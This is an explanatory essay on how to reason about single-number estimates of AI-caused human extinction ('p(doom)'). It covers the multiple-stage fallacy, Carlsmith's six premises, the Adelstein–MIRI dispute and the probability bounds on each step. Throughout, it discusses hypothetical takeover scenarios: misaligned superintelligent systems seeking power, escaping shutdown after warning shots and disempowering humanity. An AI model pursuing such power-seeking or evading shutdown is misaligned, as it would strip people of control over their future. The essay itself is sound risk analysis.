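# How Much Certainty a Very High Estimate of AI Doom Requires at Each Step

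## The dispute over single-number estimates of AI doom

"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. The exact event varies by speaker, and estimates range from under 1 per cent to near-certainty. Some people with high estimates give a single number for the whole outcome and decline to break it into steps, because they think multiplying the probabilities of steps tends to give answers that are too low. Critics reply that a catastrophe with several preconditions cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Anyone whose estimate is above 90 per cent must therefore be at least that confident in each precondition, whether or not they have listed them.

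The disagreement surfaced in an exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humanity at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, found MIRI "kind of cagey" about its own probability and guessed that it was 95 to 99 per cent. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about philosophy under the name Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the same book and arrived at 2.6 per cent. He identified five points at which something might prevent the catastrophe, estimated the chance of failure at each point given that the earlier ones had failed, and multiplied the five estimates.

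An alignment researcher (someone who works on giving AI systems the aims their makers intend) who shares the book's pessimism then answered him in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The researcher objected that this style of reasoning is so notorious around MIRI that Yudkowsky named it the multiple-stage fallacy ten years ago. Adelstein had already written in his review that he did not think he was committing the fallacy, since he had explicitly supposed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

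### Holistic and decomposed estimates

A holistic estimate is a probability that someone gives for the final outcome directly. A decomposed estimate is a probability that someone reaches by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each on the supposition that the earlier steps have already happened. For two steps the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where the upright bar means "given". A third step adds a factor P(C | A and B), and so on. The rule is a theorem of probability and neither side disputes it. They disagree about what happens when people try to use it.

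Suppose a couple plan an outdoor wedding that needs dry weather at noon for the ceremony and at six for the dinner. On a typical day that month, the chance of dry weather is 60 per cent at either hour. Weather tends to persist, so if it is dry at noon, the chance of a dry evening might be 85 per cent. The chance of dry weather at both hours is then 0.60 × 0.85, or 51 per cent. The 85 per cent is a *step probability*, the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have occurred. Using the typical 60 per cent for the evening would ignore this persistence and give 36 per cent, which is too low.

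Now suppose the couple can hire a marquee. Rain in the evening would no longer spoil the dinner, so dry weather at six is no longer a *required step*, one without which the outcome does not happen. The marquee is a *bypass route*, a way for the outcome to happen even if a listed step does not. The 51 per cent is then only a lower bound on the chance that the day goes well.

### Carlsmith's six premises

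Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the case for AI catastrophe into six premises. It concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand well enough how power over people would affect those plans. The table gives each premise in plain words, the probability he assigned to it assuming the earlier ones are true, and the running product.

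| Premise (all by 2070) | Step probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more | 65% | 14% |
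| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

No entry in the middle column expresses great doubt. The lowest is 40 per cent, and the total is still about 5.

Carlsmith did try to raise his later numbers to account for the earlier premises. He reasoned that once premises 2 and 3 hold, people are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed but that some people find tempting to deploy anyway, so the probability of serious failures "goes up a lot". He kept premise 4 at 65 per cent partly because he expected warning shots, serious but survivable AI failures that could prompt people to change course, so the premise would come true only if the world had seen several and responded badly. For premise 5, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly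 six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

Carlsmith treated the result as tentative. Low-end and high-end numbers for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10 per cent but left the six premise numbers unchanged, so a reader cannot tell which of them he had come to think too low. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species, this time with no 2070 deadline.

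### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard example of the fallacy is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to pass, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which makes a little under 2 per cent overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference-site entry that quotes Yudkowsky directly, compares this forecast with prediction markets in late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two (0.5 × 0.5), while the markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 per cent.

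The entry allows that Silver's low figure in August may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people, but it faults his estimates of 50 per cent for each of the last two stages. If Trump had already won the first four, Silver's picture of him would have been badly wrong, and both estimates would have been far too low. Yudkowsky identifies this as the first component of the fallacy, in which people multiply probabilities without raising the later ones enough to reflect success at the earlier stages. Knowing this rule, as Silver certainly did, is weak protection, because people tend to update less when they imagine a surprising success than when they watch it happen.

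Yudkowsky's next component is the neglect of alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight listed as the sixth. Adelstein's critic makes the same point about AI. Adelstein's five stages describe misaligned systems seizing power, and the critic lists other ways to lose everything: people using an obedient superintelligence for mass murder, one rogue system among many well-behaved ones, or AI slowly outcompeting humanity without any decisive attack. Adelstein does put the risk from deliberate misuse at about 8 per cent, but he doesn't include it in his 2.6 per cent estimate.

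The last component is a habit of giving middling probabilities. Few people like to assign 95 per cent to a claim about the future, and Arbital remarks that readers who have studied overconfidence may like it least. If every stage gets between 40 and 80 per cent, the answer depends largely on the number of stages, and a motivated sceptic can always add more. Multiplying stages can also overstate the risk of doom. Adelstein's critic imagines someone who splits humanity's survival into a hundred yearly stages and, knowing nothing specific about any given year, gives each a seemingly generous 99 per cent. The result is a 37 per cent chance of surviving the century, and so a 63 per cent chance of extinction, from numbers that nobody had thought about. The critic is objecting to Adelstein's remark that many of the steps are uncertain on "the outside view" (judging a claim by its general type rather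 than its details). The critic argues that someone who has chosen to imagine a chain of specific situations has to consider the details of each one.

In the passage that Arbital quotes, Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and calls it "a doomed methodology". *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the complaint to AI takeover. It argues that breaking such an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities gives estimates that are systematically too low, even when the probabilities are conditional. Its author claimed 75 per cent confidence that the post was largely correct.

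The Silver case is weak evidence for such a general verdict. In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver later said that 2 or 5 per cent had been too low and that 10 or 15 would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages at 70 per cent each come to 12 per cent, so moderately higher numbers on the same list would have given an estimate in that range. He also blamed the lack of a statistical model, and The Advocate quotes his admission that the early estimates were "educated guesses". The neuroscientist and election analyst Sam Wang agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), and added that clear signs in the data had long pointed towards Trump. A pundit who misread those signs could have given 2 per cent without listing any stages. The example shows that a list of stages can turn a bad judgement into a precise-looking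 number, but it is much harder to tell from one election whether listing the stages made Silver's judgement worse.

### The counter-charge

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection when he published his numbers. He warned readers of three biases that closely match it: people may give a premise too low a probability because they don't fully assume that the earlier ones are true, the final estimate may depend on the number of premises, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. He accepted the third outright. For instance, someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. His total was therefore a lower bound, and he considered adding a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

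Carlsmith then warned that compressing the case into only a few steps, or forecasting the outcome without any, also "risks hiding conjunctiveness", meaning the outcome's dependence on several things all happening. He added in a footnote that finding a bias in one method of estimation does not show that another method is better, and that some outcomes really do have many preconditions. As a check, he restated his case in three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He did not put much weight on this test because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

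Carlsmith's warning covers any estimate, high or low, and Adelstein applied it to Yudkowsky and Soares. He argued that sharing their near-certainty requires believing that people will build artificial agents, that they will fail to align them, that they will not ban them even after warning shots, and that the AI will be able to kill everyone. In his view, each of these claims is controversial, nobody should be certain of all of them, and the doubts compound. Even a reader who thinks things go wrong with 90 per cent probability at each of his five stages gets only 59 per cent overall, and at 80 per cent a stage the total is about one in three. This argument is *the counter-charge*, the claim that refusing to break a very high estimate into steps hides the near-certainty it requires at each one.

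Neither man used the argument to dismiss the danger. Adelstein called his own estimate of 2.6 per cent a "totally fucking insane" risk for the world to run. Alexander, whose own estimate is below 25 per cent, considers chaining uncertain assumptions a reasonable reply to the case for AI danger, but thinks it is hard to choose numbers that give the full disaster less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance within a decade. The counter-charge challenges the step from a grave risk to an almost certain one.

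Adelstein's critic gives two answers. First, if AI can destroy humanity by routes that bypass a stage, a high estimator (someone whose p(doom) is well above one half) can doubt that stage and keep the same overall estimate. Second, the critic writes that Yudkowsky and Soares became pessimistic after many years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that a reviewer who has not seen what they saw lacks the grounds to call their confidence irrational. The critic even thinks that a newcomer who finishes their short book as pessimistic as they are has probably made a mistake.

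These answers address two different questions. The first is what a very high total commits its holder to, which depends on the arithmetic and on which steps the catastrophe requires, so the bypass routes bear on it directly. The second is whether that commitment is justified. Years of failed research bear on that question, but multiplication can't settle it. Arbital's discussion of the 2016 election illustrates both. Working backwards from the market's 75 per cent, the entry arrives at about 80 per cent for Trump winning enough delegates and 90 per cent for his then surviving the convention, and it notes how overconfident the 90 would have sounded without a market behind it. Critics of a very high p(doom) make the same inference from a total to the steps beneath it. In Trump's case, the high step probabilities were reasonable. Five steps at 99 per cent each multiply to 95 per cent, but whether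 anyone is entitled to 99 per cent for a step towards AI catastrophe depends on the evidence for that step.

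## Fixing the claim: which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

Suppose a researcher thinks that if a company built superintelligence with today's methods, there is a 95 per cent chance that humanity would permanently lose control. If that happened, she puts the chance that everyone dies at only 80 per cent, because the AI might leave some people alive. She also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that some company will build superintelligence this way by 2040. If an interviewer asks for her p(doom), she can honestly say 95 per cent (loss of control, if a company builds it), 76 per cent (extinction, if a company builds it) or 46 per cent (extinction caused by a superintelligence that a company builds by 2040).

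A listener who hears only a number, say 90 per cent, has to work out how much certainty it requires at each step, and that depends on the claim. If the speaker means loss of control given that a company builds superintelligence, they must put at least 90 per cent on the AI having the wrong aims and at least 90 per cent on its overpowering humanity, but they need no opinion about whether anyone will build it. If the speaker means extinction by 2040 with no condition attached, and sees no bypass routes, they must also put at least 90 per cent on a company building it in time and on the loss of control killing everyone. The four probabilities must multiply to 90 per cent, so at most one of them can be as low as 90.

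People who work on AI risk disagree about these steps. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but whether humans would then go extinct is more controversial. Some surveys leave out extinction. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. He asked this once about a loss caused by too little technical safety research, and once about a loss caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. Someone could answer 90 per cent to both and still expect most people to survive.

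### What high estimators have put on record

Yudkowsky declines to give a number. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he compares p(doom) to an astrological sign. He objects that people with the same number may have "wildly different models", and says a useful number would be "action-conditional", meaning it would depend on what people do about the danger. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

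Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered Adelstein in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. In a footnote, he says that Yudkowsky's absolute estimates have been extremely unstable and that Yudkowsky does not know how to calibrate them. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 per cent sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. He adds that Yudkowsky does not stand behind that number.

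On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He put no number on the danger, and his claim covers only one late step, leaving open how likely it is that AIs won't care about people.

The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field cites the estimate to show how far experts differ, with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero at the other end, and mentions no deadline or condition. If Yampolskiy was assuming that someone builds superintelligence, he need not be sure that anyone will. Without that assumption, he has to be at least 99 per cent sure that someone will build it, unless he expects weaker AI to be enough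 to cause a catastrophe.

Along with these statements, the table includes two that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote together: the thesis of their book, and an answer in its online resources headed *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* The last row is from *The title is reasonable*, a forum post whose author defends the book but is somewhat less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Event | Deadline | Condition |
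|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, book | No number ("will die") | Everyone on Earth dies | None | Someone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, online answer | "Very high probability" | "Our real loved ones" die | Unstated | The international community does not intervene |
| Yudkowsky | Declines to give one; Harms guesses about 99% | Existential catastrophe | Unstated | Someone builds a strong superintelligence without an alignment breakthrough |
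| Soares, on Clearer Thinking | No number ("tend to die") | Humans die | Unstated | AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources |
| Yampolskiy, second-hand from Field | 99% | AI-caused existential catastrophe | Unstated | Unstated |
| *The title is reasonable* | "Probably true" | Everyone on Earth dies | None | Same as the book |

Both figures in the table are second-hand, and one of them is a guess. Critics who work backwards from a number therefore often have to supply it themselves. Alexander guessed 95 to 99 per cent for MIRI. Adelstein at one point paraphrased the authors' position as being "99.9% sure", which Harms calls a straw man. The choice matters because 95 per cent leaves fifty times as much room for doubt, across all the steps together, as 99.9 per cent.

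### The book's thesis, clause by clause

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give no number, but they define the event and the condition carefully. They claim that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die, and they say this is no exaggeration. They also call the situation "not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it. The title omits most of these qualifications, though the review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares often restore them in the text.

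**"Any company or group, anywhere on the planet"** makes the claim universal, so a single builder who safely built superintelligence with such methods would refute it. *The title is reasonable* points out that readers can accept the thesis and still trust at least one company to halt before a training run it can't handle, because they are predicting that this company won't build superintelligence.

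The thesis assumes that someone "builds an artificial superintelligence", which removes every step about whether that happens: whether the technology is feasible, whether companies pay for it, and whether governments ban it after a warning shot. The thesis also has no deadline. Harms points out that Yudkowsky and Soares call their title claim "an easy call" but do not say the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. They give reasons to think it is achievable, but according to the Lawfare review, their "real focus" is on what would happen if engineers succeeded.

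A reader can therefore accept the thesis and have a low p(doom). The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* comes close to this position, guessing that current projects will produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but far from generally so. The reviewer describes this as accepting the title while betting against anyone building the thing. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of the thesis but saw a 10 per cent chance of anyone building such an AI would have a p(doom) of about 10 per cent from this route.

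The definition of "superintelligence" also settles most of another step, whether the AI could defeat humanity. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), also from the online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares define it as AI so far beyond human intelligence that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any practically important domain. This definition nearly guarantees that such a system would defeat humanity if it wanted to. A sceptic who thinks no AI could overpower eight billion people therefore doubts that superintelligence can exist, which is compatible with accepting the conditional claim. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue in their sixth chapter that an AI could have this much power. They also say that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" and that a weaker AI could cause extinction. The definition doesn't support that further claim, which needs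 its own evidence.

*The title is reasonable* concedes that the phrases "current techniques" and "present understanding" are slightly unclear. It takes them to cover any AI that developers grow through opaque training, without being able to predict how powerful the next system will be or how it will handle unusual situations. Expecting researchers to learn to make such predictions, or to switch to a more transparent way of building AI, is therefore compatible with the thesis. With these conditions included, the argument for the thesis doesn't need to show that no sufficiently better method will arrive in time.

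Assuming present techniques makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* objected to asking people for their probability of doom under "present techniques", because developers will be using different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence. The answer could drastically overstate the real risk, and the commenter expected people to keep quoting it as if it were a forecast.

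**"Everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."** This is the more demanding choice of event. If an AI took permanent control and kept some people alive, the thesis would be false, even though most definitions of p(doom) would count the outcome as doom. *The title is reasonable* lists one argument for expecting this outcome, which is that an AI that cared about people even slightly might have to give up little to spare them. It puts the chance that such niceness makes some interesting difference at perhaps more than 9 per cent, but gives a smaller chance that it prevents an extremely bad outcome.

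Once a reader grants the conditions, four claims still need support. In another online answer, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares assign each to a chapter. The claims are that superintelligent machines would pursue goals, that those goals would not be what anyone intended, that the machines would do better by taking resources people need to survive, and that they could build their own infrastructure and quickly make the world uninhabitable. The Argument's reviewer adds a premise that the reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend, which is that nobody can soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own.

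*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* also qualifies the word "will", saying that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a doctor might conceivably come up with an unprecedented cure that leaves the friend paralysed. It still describes AI killing everyone as "overwhelmingly more likely".

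Later in the same answer they make a different claim, that people's "real loved ones" will die "with very high probability" if the international community does not step in to restrain the AI industry. The condition is now that governments fail to act, which does not guarantee that anyone builds superintelligence. The reference to loved ones also suggests a deadline within the lifetimes of people now alive. Taken literally, the claim requires high confidence that the industry, if left alone, will build a lethal AI within decades. The book's thesis does not require that confidence, so it could be true even if this claim were false.

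### Adelstein's estimate on the book's terms

Adelstein's 2.6 per cent answers a broader question than the one in the book's title. His five stages, with the chance that things go wrong at each, are:

- someone builds superintelligent agents (90 per cent);
- ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned (30 per cent);
- more sophisticated alignment methods fail as well (30 per cent);
- people do not shut the AI down after near-misses (40 per cent);
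- the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80 per cent).

The next table removes stages one at a time, as the book's conditions make them unnecessary. It assumes that the remaining numbers stay put.

| Assumed | Remaining calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 | 2.6% |
| Someone builds it | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 | 2.9% |
| Also, nobody shuts it down in time | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.80 | 7% |
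| Also, no new alignment methods | 0.30 × 0.80 | 24% |
| Also, it can defeat humanity | 0.30 | 30% |

Assuming only that someone builds superintelligence hardly changes the total, because Adelstein already thought this 90 per cent likely. He told Harms that his figure covered any time up to the very distant future. With a deadline of 2040, he would presumably have given a lower probability, and the assumption would have changed the total more.

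The shutdown stage drops out because Adelstein's near-misses happen before the AI reaches full capacity. If people respond by banning the technology, nobody builds superintelligence and the book's condition is not met. Harms regroups the stages in the same way, keeping only the questions of whether people build it (a warning shot might stop them) and whether things turn out fine if they do. On that grouping, Adelstein gives a 7 per cent chance of a bad outcome if people build it, which is above the 5 per cent that Harms regards as the least an informed person could give. However, if people shut down a system that was already superintelligent, the stage would have to stay, because someone would have built superintelligence and humanity would have survived, which would count against the thesis.

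Whether to drop the stage for new alignment methods depends on what counts as "remotely like current techniques". Adelstein's examples include training an AI in many environments, reading its written reasoning, and testing it in situations that it mistakes for the real world. Harms complains that several of these overlap with ordinary training, and suggests merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91 per cent chance of success. If such methods count as current, the thesis implies that they would fail too, and Adelstein's estimate for the thesis stays at 7 per cent. If a method good enough to work would count as a departure from present understanding, the stage is dropped and the estimate rises to 24 per cent, more than three times as high.

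Holding the other numbers fixed is a convenient simplification, because each is conditional on the earlier stages. Adelstein's 80 per cent for the AI being able to win, for example, is conditional on there having been no decisive near-misses. A world that had seen several near-misses and carried on regardless might be better defended or more reckless, and his list does not show which he would expect.

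The 30 per cent in the last row is supported by more than the calculation. Adelstein defines catastrophic misalignment by default as a situation where building a superintelligence with roughly current methods "would kill or disempower everyone". This is almost the book's thesis, except that it includes disempowerment as well as death. He therefore directly estimates the probability of this broader thesis at about 30 per cent, and that of extinction alone would be somewhat lower.

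The gap between 2.6 per cent and the 95 or more that Alexander attributes to MIRI exists partly because the estimates address different questions. On nearly the same question, the estimates are 30 and 95 per cent. That is still a large disagreement, mainly about whether present training methods would leave a superintelligence with disastrous aims. The book's thesis does not require two of the beliefs that Adelstein, in his counter-charge, says Yudkowsky and Soares must hold: that people will build artificial agents and that they will not ban them after warning shots. But the sentence about loved ones does require confidence that the industry will succeed if nobody intervenes.

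### Whether the book asks readers to be nearly certain

Harms's more basic objection to critics who attack the authors' confidence is that the book's thesis is a claim about AI, and the authors do not argue that readers should believe it with more than 90 per cent probability. Harms thinks a reader who finds the evidence inconclusive needs more evidence, and that this is not a flaw in the idea itself.

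One commenter agreed that the book shouldn't make readers that confident, but thought the authors should still explain their own confidence. A reader of a book with this title expects to learn why extinction is almost certain, and the commenter found only reasons why it might happen. The commenter suggested that the introduction say the full case would not fit and summarise what had convinced the authors. Even after reading the book, the commenter could not explain why Yudkowsky was so much more confident than Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. The commenter gave Christiano's estimate as a 20 per cent chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI.

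Another participant replied that no short summary could satisfy everyone, because readers doubt different steps. As an example, the participant offered the section headings of a MIRI essay. According to one heading, building superintelligences with the wrong goals would be "lethally dangerous". The first commenter answered that a person could agree with every heading and still think the title claim had much more than a 1 per cent chance of being false. This seems right, since people fairly often survive things that are lethally dangerous.

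*The title is reasonable* defends the book but calls it a mistake not to mention MIRI's own workshops on making AI accept correction, where mathematicians failed to find a really good idea. Mentioning them would at least have pointed readers to where the confidence comes from. The reviewer in The Argument, who agrees with about half of what the book's authors say, concludes that they prove "a fair bit less" than they state.

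Harms is right that the thesis could be true even if Yudkowsky and Soares are too sure of it. Their call for a ban does not depend on near-certainty either. The Argument explains Yudkowsky's position by comparison with a plane that has an even chance of crashing, which any sensible person would keep on the ground while engineers ran tests. But Harms's defence covers only what Yudkowsky and Soares ask of their readers. In their online answer, they describe their own confidence with the words "overwhelmingly" and "very high probability", and critics can reasonably ask them to justify it.

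## Calculating what a high total demands of each step

How much confidence someone with a high estimate has to justify depends on the total and on the list of required steps. Take a total of 95 per cent, the low end of Alexander's guess about MIRI. Suppose for now that catastrophe happens only if every step on the list happens.

### No step can be less likely than the total

Write P for the total and p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ for the step probabilities. Then

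P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

No probability is greater than 1, so multiplying one step's probability by the others can never increase it. Each step's probability must therefore be at least as high as the total, P. Someone who puts the total at 95 per cent and one step at 90 per cent contradicts themselves, because the total could not exceed 90 per cent even if every other step were certain.

The same limit applies even without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If the catastrophe can't happen without a step, that step must be at least as probable as the catastrophe. A critic can therefore test one step without settling the other steps or their order. The limit also applies to any group of steps combined. For a total of 95 per cent, two steps at 96 per cent each pass the test separately, but their product is 92 per cent, which is too low.

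Adelstein relies on this limit twice in his review, *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He points out that his 90 per cent for the first stage alone puts him below Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. He also gives "around coinflip odds" that warning shots would lead to a ban, which he considers enough by itself to rule out near-certain doom. If a ban would prevent the catastrophe, a 50 per cent chance of one limits the total to 50 per cent. Both arguments are sound against an unconditional forecast, but they don't apply to the thesis in the book's title, which assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

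### Sharing the doubt equally

The lower bound is lenient, because it allows one step to carry all the doubt. If a high estimator instead has the same confidence in every step, each must equal the n-th root of the total:

p = P^(1/n)

For a total of 95 per cent and six equally probable steps, each step needs a probability of 99.1 per cent, the sixth root of 0.95. The table gives the result for other totals and numbers of steps.

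| Total | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Someone with a high estimate can be less certain of some steps than this only if they are more certain of others. A step fails in about one case in 117 at 99.1 per cent, and in about one in 1,000 at 99.9 per cent.

The longer lists require more certainty at each step, but they need not describe a more confident person. Suppose someone is 98.3 per cent sure that attempts to align a superintelligence will fail. A critic splits this into the failure of ordinary training and the failure of more sophisticated methods, and works out that the person must be 99.15 per cent sure of each. Since 0.9915 × 0.9915 is about 0.983, the person's opinion has not changed, and the critic has only divided the same 1.7 per cent doubt between two steps. The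 multiple-stage fallacy, by contrast, is to add stages without raising the probability of each.

In practice, people who merge or split steps rarely get exactly the same answer. Carlsmith's last three premises (serious failures, permanent loss of human control, and the destruction of humanity's potential) multiply to about 25 per cent, but when he merged them into one step in his shorter version, he gave it 20 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the shorter version omits his premise about strong incentives, so the merged step assumes less. A gap of five percentage points hardly matters when the total is 5 per cent, and his two versions agree closely, but it equals the entire remaining doubt of someone whose total is 95 per cent.

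### How doubts add up

Call the probability that a step fails, given that all earlier steps have happened, the doubt about that step. It is 1 minus the step probability. A chain of three steps can break at the first, or get past the first and break at the second, or get past both and break at the third. Writing u for each doubt,

total doubt = u₁ + p₁u₂ + p₁p₂u₃

In an appendix, for example, Carlsmith restated his three premises as ways for things to go well. He gave a 35 per cent chance that the dangerous systems would not be feasible by 2070, a 65 per cent chance that, if they were feasible, safe ones would not be much harder to build, and an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if safe ones were much harder to build. The chance of safety is then 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80), which is about 95 per cent. The second and third figures apply only if things have not gone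 well at the earlier steps, so adding all three directly would give an impossible 180 per cent.

When every step is very likely, almost every case reaches the later steps, so adding up the doubt at each step gives nearly the exact total doubt. If three steps are each 98 per cent likely, their doubts of 2 percentage points add up to 6, and the exact total is 5.9.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents the general theorem, first established by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. If an argument's premises guarantee its conclusion, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If three premises each have a 1 in 11 chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 3 in 11 chance of being false. A fourth such premise raises the maximum to 4 in 11. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*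 (2026), a paper about chains of reasoning by large language models, gives the version for successive stages. If each stage succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the δs.

This result can help someone defending a high estimate. If they show that the doubts about six required steps sum to no more than five percentage points, the total must be at least 95 per cent. A critic needs an upper limit on how much doubt a person with a given total can have. If the total probability is P, the sum of the doubts about the steps is at most −ln P, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a total of 95 per cent, the sum must lie between 5 and 5.13 percentage points, however many steps there are. For 90 per cent, it must lie between 10 and 10.54.

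A total of 95 per cent leaves room for about five percentage points of doubt across the whole list. In a list of six steps, someone who gives one step 97 per cent has used three of those points and must give the other five an average of about 99.6 per cent each. If one step gets 95 per cent, all the remaining steps must be certain, given that this one happens.

A critic who questions a high estimator has to ask how likely each step is given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the estimator instead considers each of six steps separately, without assuming that any of the others has happened, and gives each one 95 per cent. If only one step ever fails at a time, the total doubt is 30 points and the total is 70 per cent. If the steps always fail together, the total doubt is only 5 points and the total is 95 per cent. The six answers are therefore consistent with a total of 95 per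 cent. If the estimator still answers 95 per cent for each step after assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 74 per cent.

### Bypass routes

These calculations assume that humanity is safe whenever a step fails. With bypass routes, that is no longer so. Let s be the probability that a step happens, and b the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't. If catastrophe were certain whenever the step happened, the total would be

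P = s + (1 − s) × b

which rearranges to

s = (P − b) / (1 − b)

With a total of 95 per cent, people escape catastrophe in 5 per cent of cases. If b is 50 per cent, people escape half the time when the step fails, so the step can fail in at most 10 per cent of cases and s must be at least 90 per cent. If b is 80 per cent, they escape one time in five when the step fails, so the step can fail in at most 25 per cent of cases and s must be at least 75 per cent. The table shows the lowest probability that someone with a high total can give the step.

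| Total | b = 0 | b = 20% | b = 50% | b = 80% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 87.5% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 93.8% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 98.8% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Weak bypass routes barely lower the certainty a step requires. Even if b is 20 per cent, a person whose total is 95 per cent must still give the step almost 94 per cent. Very strong routes lower it much more. If b is 90 per cent, the same person can give the step 50 per cent.

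The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that catastrophe is certain once the step happens. If catastrophe is only 97 per cent likely at that point, and b is 50 per cent, the step must have a probability of 95.7 per cent, almost the same as if every step were required and catastrophe were certain. Doubt about the other steps offsets the reduction in the required probability that the bypass route allows.

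The same calculation works for a whole list of steps if b is the chance of catastrophe when at least one step fails. The product of the steps' probabilities must then be (P − b) / (1 − b). If the total is 95 per cent and b is 80 per cent, the product must be 75 per cent, so six equally likely steps need a probability of 95.3 per cent each. Without bypass routes, they would need 99.1 per cent each. Someone who believes in strong bypass routes can therefore keep a high total with only ordinary confidence in each step.

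### How strong are the bypass routes?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives very little weight to power-seeking scenarios outside its six premises. Carlsmith considered adding a percentage point or two for them, which corresponds to a b of 1 or 2 per cent. He wrote that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that even one premise was false. With b at 2 per cent, each step still needs a probability of at least 94.9 per cent for the total to reach 95 per cent. However, Carlsmith counted only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power, so someone who also counts it as doom when AI empowers the wrong people should use a larger b.

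An economic model shows how a bypass route can apply to some steps and not others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines the probability of doom as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

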